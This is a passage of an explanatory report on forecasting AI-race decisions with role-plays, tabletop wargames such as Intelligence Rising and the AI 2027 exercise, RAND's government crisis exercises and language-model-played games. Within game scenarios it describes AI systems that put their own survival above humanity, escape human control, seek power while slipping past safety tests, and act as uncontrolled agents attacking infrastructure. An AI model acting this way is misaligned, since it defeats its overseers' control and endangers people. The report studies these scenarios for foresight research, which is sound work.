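| Staff | Pay, valuable shares, interesting work and, for some, more caution | Refuse the work, speak out or leave |
| Investors | A return on their money | Withhold funds or hire the staff |
| Government customer | A capable system with few limits on its use | Offer, change or cancel a contract |

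Governments can have conflicting goals too. By July 2025 the US Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The US government can also investigate these companies and regulate their products, and it restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which it sees as its main competitor in AI. As a regulator it might want Alder to delay a risky model, but as a buyer it might want the model soon, and it might also fear that a delay would help China.

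A player told only to "protect the public" will probably regulate too readily. If the description includes all three aims, the player has to rank them, and that ranking may determine the forecast. In a real government, the officials who care most about each aim often work in different departments, and the result may depend on which department the president listens to.

### More flexible roles and what they cost

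The forecaster can put these disagreements into the role-play by using several players for each organisation. Armstrong recommends matching the number of people in the real situation when the forecaster knows it. Suppose she gives Alder and Birch four players each, one for every position in the table except the government customer, who becomes part of a three-person government. The role-play then has eleven players and 55 pairs who could make a deal or fall out, up from four players and six pairs when each company had two players.

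The extra players add fairly little work. Based on Green's estimate for student players, ten sessions would take the equivalent of about 18 expert hours instead of 7. Researching the roles takes more work, because someone has to find out what Alder's investors and staff want and how much power they have. Every new role is also another chance to get something wrong.

Players can also have private goals. In the Panalba experiment, each player had a separate role description and instructions not to discuss it with the others. Alder's chief executive could secretly fear dismissal, or the head of its lab could have a job offer from Birch. This lets players bluff and misread each other, as real managers do. But private goals are hard for an outsider to discover. If the forecaster makes up the job offer, and the head of the lab leaves in most sessions, she has learned only what would follow if her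 guess were right.

To allow for a crisis like OpenAI's, she could let the board dismiss the chief executive during play. A new player would then take over, using a description of the most likely successor written in advance. But sessions would no longer follow the same course. If Alder's board dismisses its chief executive in two sessions out of ten, she has some evidence about how likely a dismissal is, but almost none about what the successor would do.

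The forecaster can run sessions with altered role descriptions without extra players, and even a small addition to a description can matter. Autor describes a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment in which researchers asked players to list the weaknesses in their own case, and those players were much less biased. The forecaster could change one duty at a time, as Armstrong did with Upjohn's board. In half the sessions, Alder's managers would have promised to pause whenever their safeguards were inadequate, and in the other half they would have promised to do so only if they were also well ahead of Birch.

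Suppose that Alder pauses in 80 per cent of sessions with the unconditional promise and 20 per cent with the conditional one. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the unconditional promise will still be in force when Alder decides, she should put the chance of a pause at

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 per cent.

If she thinks the promise has only a 40 per cent chance of lasting, the answer falls to 44 per cent. She gets the 80 and the 20 from the role-play, but she has to judge for herself how likely the promise is to last, from the company's record and the pressure it is under.

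This method also requires many sessions if she varies several goals. Four goals with two versions each make 16 combinations, and running each combination five times would take 80 sessions. She would do better to vary only the goal she is least sure of, and to add a separate board or staff only if Alder's decision seems likely to depend on an argument inside the company.

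## Games in which players run AI companies and states

A role-play that gives Alder a separate board and staff is more detailed, but it still leaves out most of an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, a game by Avin and colleagues, players run two countries and two technology companies over several simulated years.

A game on this scale needs what game designers call adjudication, in which someone decides what happens after a team acts. In Intelligence Rising, for example, a team might ban chip exports or start a research project, and the players' later choices depend on the result. Green's role-plays didn't need adjudication, because the settlement his nurses and managers reached was the forecast. Adjudication makes a game's results harder to interpret, because an event may come from the players, the rules or the person running the game.

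### From free-form play to fixed rules

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces the game to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out a role-play with no fixed structure. For the next two years, players mostly chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten of their actions was supposed to be something they thought only 10 per cent likely.

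In one of these sessions, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment in their world had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions caused.

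Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", his understanding of how AI, companies and governments work. They tried to keep that model accurate by following the research, and after each session they asked players to record any disagreement with his rulings. They also struggled to find patterns across such different scenarios.

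A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first version of the game Intelligence Rising to have a full set of rules. The designers held a second workshop in February 2020, began testing an online version that April and went back to in-person games in 2022. CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

The fixed rules made sessions easier to compare, but they still reflected the judgement of the designers, who decided in advance much of what a facilitator had previously decided during play, such as which technologies were possible and what had to come before them.

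### What happens in a turn

The teams start each turn by negotiating. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out the results of all the moves together.

A team's moves each turn include up to two policy actions, in which it can try almost anything, publicly or secretly. A government that uses both on a trade dispute has none left for AI that turn. To carry out an action, a team draws on its budget or on its soft power (influence), hard power (military) or cyber power.

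The other moves are in research. Each team divides a limited amount of AI "talent" between projects on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier technologies unlock later ones. Each technology also makes new products or capabilities available. The team rolls one die for every unit of talent it puts into a project.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that puts six dice into more powerful AI has a 67 per cent chance of success. If it moves three of them to safety research, its chance falls to 42 per cent. As in the laboratory race, caution slows development, and how much it does so depends on a number the designers chose.

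The 2020 version also kept a score for "world chaos", a general measure of instability. This included the danger that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems such as inequality and climate change.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, that took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Their data are the reflections of the game's three senior facilitators, whom an expert in structured elicitation helped to articulate their views. The facilitators considered what policymakers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which strategies and storylines kept coming up, and how running the game had changed their own views.

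Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the designers' finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". In the games, the firms stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system, and the designers have become more worried about this over the years.

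International agreements on AI also emerged repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity often proved critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the whole course of a game. (A later section compares these patterns with what companies and governments did in 2026.)

The patterns are plausible, but the study is weak evidence for a forecast. Three of the four authors had helped to develop the game, and the paper describes the study as an analysis of their own experiences. People who have spent years ruling on how AI races turn out may best remember the games that fit their expectations. An analyst forecasting Alder's release would want to know in how many of the 43 games a company released a model it thought unsafe, and what it knew about its rivals at the time. The paper uses words like "generally" and "sometimes", which she can't convert into a percentage.

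Even exact counts would not correct an error shared by all the games. For example, if the technology tree makes AGI too easy to reach, it does so in all 43 games.

The designers point out several limits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching. They say full-scale wargames model complex behaviour better but can take days to play and a year to plan. They also note that cyber incidents often arise in the game, but that it is too focused on strategy to explore them in detail. This is a considerable drawback because the facilitators consider cybersecurity so important.

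In the first few games with the new rules, Avin and colleagues also noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but knew much less about the chief executive of a technology company or the head of its AI lab. This is a problem because forecasters most want to predict the release decisions of these company leaders.

### How a company came to break an agreement

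Five people once played the game online, and the facilitator and several players later wrote about it. Their accounts show how Alphabet came to decide, in the game, to pursue AGI in breach of an international agreement.

The two players running the United States wanted everyone to share safety research and stop making AI more capable. After several turns of bargaining, they secured the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they had negotiated most of it. Under the agreement, the United States would police Alphabet and China would police Tencent. The American players thought this would stop the race, but then learned that companies without a player, which the facilitator controlled, were still making their AI more capable.

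China's player had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. In this version, a team won if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in any one resource for a full turn, and China was about to do so. The Americans therefore told Alphabet that they would ignore research into cyber weapons, which broke their own agreement. Alphabet's player went further and began work on AGI. He reasoned that another company would otherwise build it first, and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research.

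He had wanted to keep the project secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and by the time he had assigned his talent, it was too late to hide it. The Americans had already used both their actions for the turn and couldn't stop him, and one of them later described spending two minutes pulling his hair.

In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet had only one die left to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States struck back with nuclear weapons but lost, and China then developed its own advanced AI system. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe.

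The company broke a safety agreement because it feared its rivals, but that fear came largely from the game's rules. A real American government would worry about China's growing cyber power, but it wouldn't expect to lose everything at the end of the turn. The two-action limit also left the Americans unable to respond to Alphabet, whereas a real government could have called an emergency meeting.

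The choice of players also affected the game. The person playing China had played before and had asked for the role expecting the others, who had come through an AI safety programme, to be kind and cooperative. While copying out a new draft of the agreement, this player left out a promise not to hack, and the US players signed without noticing. One of the US players said he kept switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had got into government. His instructions apparently did not make clear whether he should play the real person or himself.

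### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise that begins much closer to the most dangerous moment. It is based on the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous, and the exercise lets players look for others.

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* project guided the game. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months. In the first rounds, the AI became more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, regardless of what the players did.

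Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would save itself if it had to choose between its own survival and doing right by humanity. In other sessions, the player has drawn the AI's goals from a range of good, bad and mixed ones. The random draw reflects the project's view that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. It also means that chance determines one of the most important facts in the game.

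Adler points out that a human player can't think of everything a superintelligent AI would do. This could make the AI in the game too weak, or the facilitator may give it too much power. A participant in two other sessions doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

The game's starting scenario has changed. An earlier version began in April 2027, when an American company had just built an AI that wrote code better than any human and China had stolen a copy. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, China, the press and the public, and the leadership and safety team of an AI company.

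The facilitator has to judge hard technical questions quickly, such as whether a safety test would reveal an AI's real goals. One player, who had spent more than six hours on a session, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies instead of rushed rulings from the facilitator.

### Two sessions with opposite endings

The participant who doubted the AI's persuasiveness described two sessions. In the first, the US government was more competent, and more worried about AI, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, but it also refused to accept American dominance in AI, and the AIs won easily.

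The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause while it is ahead, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise it will probably lose the race. China made a counterproposal in the first session, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that isn't worried and expects to win.

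This is a good argument, and it extends the earlier point that the least worried party can prevent a pause. But two sessions add very little evidence for it. The players in the first US government had instructions to seek a pause, so their session isn't evidence of how likely a real US government is to want one. At most, it suggests that a pause is achievable if Washington wants it badly enough.

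The two sessions may have differed in their AIs as well as their governments. In the second, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the developers missed the danger because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. The account doesn't include the AI's goals in the first session. If half of all draws produced a harmless AI, for example, two sessions would get different kinds of AI half the time by chance.

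China might also have done better with a bolder player or an earlier start. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early in the game. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or find allies.

A reader of the account questioned another of the exercise's assumptions, that five groups of AIs would hold about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. He expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, since even copies of one model can receive different instructions. A participant defended the assumption, saying that computing power is concentrated and that one company's AIs would mostly share the same instructions. The disagreement matters because a few large, united groups of AIs could probably seize power more easily than millions working against each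 other.

### What the players decided and what others decided for them

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising played in Paris by 12 academics, AI researchers and former officials. The US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, and the players came close to a war between nuclear powers. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

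The table separates the players' part in these games from everything else.

| Event | What the players did | What came from the rules, brief or facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet pursues AGI despite an agreement | Broke the agreement and chose the project | China was one turn from winning, and companies without players kept going |
| The Paris game nears war over Taiwan | Blocked chip exports | The moderator's ruling that an invasion was now more likely |
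| Humanity dies out in the Paris game | Spent nothing on safety one turn, and later deployed a model that might be unsafe | Human-level AI was possible by 2027, and the model could escape |
| The humans pause AI and win | Negotiated the terms | A competent, worried US government with orders to seek a pause |
| The AIs win | Failed to agree on a pause | A late start, an American lead in computing power and the AI's random goals |

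The players' decisions are more useful to a forecaster than the games' endings. Suppose a team deploys a risky model and the facilitator rolls a ten-sided die to decide what happens. The deployment will end in disaster in about two games out of ten if a roll of 1 or 2 means disaster, and in about eight if anything from 1 to 8 does. The team made the same decision in both cases, so the difference in the number of disasters reflects only the odds that someone chose for the die.

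Even the teams' decisions depend on the moderator's rulings. If the moderator in Paris had ruled that China would respond to the export ban by building its own chips, the teams would have spent the next turn on something other than Taiwan. A single early ruling can therefore affect every later choice, and the effect is hard to trace afterwards.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a partial remedy: when a game needs more objectivity, a separate group, known as a white cell, adjudicates. An easier check would be to show the list of moves to a second facilitator with a different view of AI. If the two facilitators would have ruled differently on most of the important moves, a forecaster should put little weight on how the game ended.

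### Whether the rules produce the racing

Much of the racing seems to come from the rules. Intelligence Rising is specifically about conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. Avin and colleagues limited each team's talent partly to create an "adversarial tension" between the players. In the version with the Singapore Agreement, either one team won or everyone lost, which encourages racing much as the winner-takes-all prize did in the laboratory game. TIME makes the broader criticism that the designers' belief in powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years is "baked into the game's rules".

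But the rules don't fully explain how the players behaved. Teams could have cooperated, and many tried. One of the American players worked for the Singapore Agreement because he liked cooperation, although the game didn't reward it. In Paris, the moderator told the teams that they might stand a chance if they worked together, but they raced anyway because they distrusted each other. The published rules also don't require companies to promise governments more safety than they deliver. If companies did this in many games with different players, it would be a more interesting finding than the racing.

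The designers admit that the game is a flawed tool for predicting the future. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is still useful for exploring plausible futures, because players can attempt so many different actions. Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, told TIME he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

This is a reasonable defence of a teaching game, which can exaggerate the pressure to race so that players feel it. It is a weaker defence of the advice the designers draw from the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also hope to provide "valuable foresight" for policymakers, and officials who hear that agreements on AI often proved fragile in the game will naturally take this as a prediction about real ones.

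The designers could find out how much of the racing comes from the rules by changing them. Wargame researchers already use "alternative conditions games", which vary the players' circumstances to see how their decisions change. Half the groups could play under a rule that one team wins or everyone loses, and the other half under a rule that lets all the teams win together, with the same briefs and facilitators. If teams raced about as often under both rules, the either-or rule could not be the main cause. The 43 games can't settle the question because their form stayed largely the same. The next section covers games run by RAND, an American research organisation, that focus more narrowly on governments.

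## Exercises on how governments would respond

In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator has to rule on almost everything the players attempt. RAND's main series of AI exercises needs far fewer rulings, because the players act for one government and respond to a scripted crisis. This makes the sessions quick to run and easy to repeat. But the rival's part is scripted too, and its replies are often what a forecaster most wants to predict.

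### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND calls these exercises "Day After AGI". Its report *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier exercises in this format, called "The Day After", which RAND used to study nuclear proliferation and then information warfare.

In many of the AI exercises, the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical session. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss what it means, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president.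 They then hear a second briefing, in which the crisis has developed further, usually for the worse, and discuss it again.

RAND asks for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests and duties of an office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. This is close to telling players to act as themselves, and it suits RAND's purpose of drawing on their experience.

Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because nobody can foresee the technology's effects well enough to legislate for them in advance. Notetakers at the exercises therefore record which questions the players struggled with and which capabilities and ready-made plans they wished the government had. Rich Girven of RAND writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". He counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400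 player hours.

That goal affects what a forecaster can learn from the exercises. If researchers ask a committee what it lacks, it will list gaps, and most of RAND's reports do call for better information about AI systems and for plans written in advance. A forecaster would rather know what each committee recommended, how many members agreed, and whether a small change in the script would have changed their minds.

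### A Chinese programme and an American company

Two Moonshots is the scenario most like an AI race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first briefing, US intelligence says the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Girven says the players across RAND's series were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and that even experienced policymakers struggled in this scenario.

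The players had to judge two technical claims: China's timetable and the company's announcement. They often favoured investing capital in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who cared more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach a working understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the U.S. government's usual procedures.

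In the terms of the race models described earlier, the players disagreed about how much second place is worth and how likely a disaster is. Forecasters can look for these beliefs in the speeches and records of real officials. The disagreement also means that a committee's recommendation may depend mostly on who its members are. A president who appoints people worried about China will probably get a different recommendation from one who appoints people worried about safety.

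With only six runs, even a unanimous recommendation to back the company would leave a Wilson interval of 61 to 100 per cent.

Other games suggest that worries at home could restrain a government that wants to race. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, in which AI disrupts the economy. Players found no easy way to choose between adopting AI faster to keep pace with China, which could worsen instability at home, and slowing down, which could leave the United States behind economically and geopolitically. The briefings in Two Moonshots centre on China and an AI company, not on unemployment, so the scenario may make acceleration look more attractive than it would to a government facing angry voters.

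### A rival's sudden lead

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, the newsletter Faster, Please!'s summary of RAND's report, describes six sessions of the Cyber Surprise exercise, held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national-security officials. In the scenario, China already has a powerful AI system, and US intelligence learns that it can find and repair weaknesses in software at unprecedented speed. American spies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications firms, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't settle whether the Chinese government, an AI outside its control or someone else is responsible.

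Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested trying to steal the model. Several saw the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. They knew too little about the Chinese system, or about the progress of comparable American models, to tell whether that fear was justified.

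This response is more warlike than the one players often favoured in Two Moonshots. The two scenarios differ in too many ways to show that governments invest when a rival announces a plan and attack when the rival succeeds, though that is plausible. Cyber Surprise includes attacks on the American economy and access that is about to vanish, and either could make players more aggressive even if China had no lead in AI. The newsletter's word "many" also doesn't establish whether any committee as a whole recommended sabotage.

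A third scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much can depend on identifying the attacker. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the committee doesn't know who launched it. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls.

Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw that the government could hardly do both. A forecaster could treat these responses as two conditional predictions, but would still have to estimate how likely officials are to blame China before the evidence is clear.

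The mix of players also matters when interpreting the results. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible in an exercise about preparedness, but it means the four runs are not exact repeats.

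RAND has since combined Cyber Surprise with four other scenarios in a report on 26 games about a possible loss of control, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the other scenarios concern energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. Themes that recur across such different crises are a good guide to what governments should prepare for, but they are weak evidence of how often governments would attack or bargain with a rival. The report may include some of the six Cyber Surprise sessions already described, so adding the totals from different RAND reports could count some sessions twice.

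### Acting against a national champion

A regulator in an AI race may have to restrict a company that its own government wants to succeed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced this problem. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each of three sessions, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

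In the first turn, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly funded and backed its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. Officials have no independent way to assess the model, so they have to rely on what the developer tells them about its risks.

In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Restricting FlowGPT would now give the public little protection, because criminals can switch to the other model and the government can't recall the copies. The national company would also lose customers. The government now faces the same problem that Alder faces when it expects Birch to release whatever happens.

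The officials considered measures such as limiting access to the AI model and testing critical systems with simulated attacks. They thought they could use public funding and government contracts to press developers for more information. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. International cooperation seemed necessary, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

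One of the more useful observations for a forecaster is that the officials, without an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Real cabinets could easily do the same, especially if declaring a crisis would embarrass the ministers who had funded the company. Three sessions, one in each country, can't show how long such a delay would last or whether a difference between two sessions came from the players or the national government.

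The order of the turns makes it hard to measure the effect of the competitor. If officials favoured restrictions in the first turn and opposed them in the second, the open-weight model might have changed their minds, or they might have had longer to think about the drawbacks. RAND could distinguish between these explanations by giving half the groups a second turn in which the attacks continue but no competitor appears.

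Players in another RAND scenario also disagreed about restricting AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their disagreement gives forecasters a reason to doubt that a disaster would lead straight to strict regulation.

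### Nobody plays the opponent

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games that use another scenario, in which players act as policymakers while China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs. The scripted Chinese campaign begins with information operations and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players can discuss how to deter China, but no one plays a Chinese leader who could change course.

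The other scenarios have the same gap:

| Exercise | Runs | Government the players act for | What the script decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | United States | China's programme and the company's request for support |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | United States | China's new system and the cyberattacks |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | United States | The attack and the discovery that AI agents caused it |
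| Societal Warfare | 7 | United States | China's campaign and its escalation |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | United States | The pandemic and the race for similar weapons |
| European exercises | 3 | A European state | The misuse of FlowGPT and the competitor's release |

Green's accuracy results for simulated interaction don't carry over to these exercises. In his role-plays of disputes, people playing the other side could refuse an offer, make a threat or give way. In Two Moonshots, a Principals Committee that wants an entente doesn't have to negotiate it with anyone playing China, so its members have to imagine how Beijing would respond. That part of the exercise is role thinking, which did little better than chance in Green and Armstrong's tests.

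The committee members do interact, however, and this may still have some predictive value. A government's decision sometimes depends mainly on an argument between departments, which a Day After exercise could capture. Role-play did fairly well on Green's Zenith Investment case, which was also an argument within one committee. But Zenith is only one case, and its players chose from a fixed list, while RAND's players can recommend a mixture of measures. The comparison is also less helpful when the departments are arguing about what a rival will do.

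Cyber Surprise had no Chinese team, which could bias its results in either direction. Players may have favoured sabotage partly because no opposing team could retaliate, but a Chinese team might have threatened them and made them more aggressive. Governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes used force even though other players could respond, so a live opponent doesn't guarantee restraint.

RAND could test whether a live opponent changes the recommendations by putting a second group in another room to play the Chinese leadership. The two groups would receive separate briefings and exchange messages between turns. Ten sessions with the second group and ten without it would give a rough answer, and would require about ten more players in half the sessions. The second group would need people who know Chinese politics well, since American analysts might otherwise act the way Americans imagine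 Chinese leaders would.

RAND has experience with such games. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong describes one in which a player makes choices for the US Department of Defense while others play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. She calls these opponents "living adversaries" and stresses that they work out their own strategies.

### When a state would attack a rival's programme

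Two newer RAND games deal with relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about how AGI could change geopolitics. It covers the decisions national leaders make as they bring AGI into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. RAND draws lessons from the game about how nations might behave. These lessons are closer to a forecast than a list of missing capabilities is, but they cover a far wider range of decisions than Green's role-plays did.

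Breakwater is about the narrower question of when the United States or China would use a cyberattack, military force or another hostile act to slow the other's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) adds the questions of how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its first findings as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, so they are ideas to test in later games and not yet evidence of how often a state would attack.

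Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their prediction that if one state races towards a strategic monopoly, others "will not sit by quietly" but will act to disable its AI projects. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage any state from trying.

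The idea has reached government discussions. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. It recommends that governments consider "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to make sudden escalation less likely. This advice makes most sense if states would sabotage a dangerous programme and could recognise limited sabotage. If they would hesitate to carry out sabotage, the threat of it might not deter anyone.

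The most useful results from these games will probably be comparisons. RAND could tell some players that a rival is one year from AGI and others that it is ten years away. If the first group attacked much more often, that would support the view that short timelines make the race less stable. It would be weaker evidence of how likely a real attack is, because nobody dies in a game and players may take risks that a president would refuse.

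Adjudication matters in Breakwater too. Players will probably use sabotage more often if the rules usually let it succeed in secret, so readers should check those rules before attributing players' restraint or aggression to the nature of AI competition.

Formal models can show which assumptions matter. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include growing risks from misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology. These risks could create conditions for cooperation. Breakwater could vary the same risks to test whether people respond as the model predicts. The test would be worthwhile because people in the laboratory race did not respond as predicted.

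### From a recommendation to a decision

Even a perfect simulation of the Principals Committee would predict only its advice, because the president makes the decision. For example, the committee might recommend an entente with China in 60 per cent of sessions and countermeasures in the rest. The president might always accept advice to take countermeasures, but accept an entente only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise order countermeasures. The chance of an entente would then be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, even though the committee recommended one in most sessions.

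A government may also be unable to carry out what its advisers want. In every run of Robot Insurgency, players tried to shut down systems that the AI agents might have infected. But they noted that the US government had little ability to do this and would need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them abroad. A forecast based on their recommendation would predict a shutdown that might not be possible.

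Other recommendations depend on governments that took no part in the discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They acknowledge that this would require international cooperation, probably including the United States and China. Support for the idea in Ottawa is weak evidence that either country would agree.

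To learn more about how advice differs from decisions, RAND could end each session by asking players to write down, without consulting each other, what the committee should recommend and what the real government would probably do. The predictions would still be opinions, but they would come from well-informed people who had just spent two hours on the problem. If a similar crisis occurred, RAND could compare both sets of answers with what the government did.

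## Language models as the players

RAND took about a year to complete 52 runs of its Day After exercises. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play every part in a written game. According to an article in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, this makes it possible to complete hundreds of runs in hours, instead of dozens over months.

This would solve one of the forecaster's main problems. With ten sessions, she could hardly tell whether a change to the description of Alder had changed its release decision. With 200 sessions on each version, a gap of about 10 percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance. She could also change only one sentence between versions, keeping everything else the same, which is hard with people because every new group has different personalities. But she wants to predict what Alder's managers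 will do, and the sessions would only show how language models act in Alder's position.

### How a model plays a role

A game with language-model players usually has four parts. The designer writes each model a role prompt describing the party it represents and what that party wants. All the models receive a shared state, which is a record of what has happened so far. Each model then makes a sealed move, without seeing what the others have chosen that turn. A computer program or another language model adjudicates, and the result goes into the record for the next turn.

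*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which players can attempt anything they can put into words. Each player receives the history of the game, a short description of its character (a persona), and a question about what it will do. Several models can form a team, whose leader combines their proposals into one. Another model then turns all the plans into a story of the next month or year. Its instructions contain the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", so it can add a riot or an accident that no player planned. It sometimes also invents plans for the players, which a forecaster could mistake for the players' own decisions.

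To test whether personas matter, Hogan and Brennen had models lead two imaginary countries that both claimed the same province. The researchers told "doves" to avoid war at all costs and "hawks" to pursue their country's aims even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. Chance can't explain a difference that large. But the instructions practically settled whether the models would accept a war, so the result mainly shows that the models followed them. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

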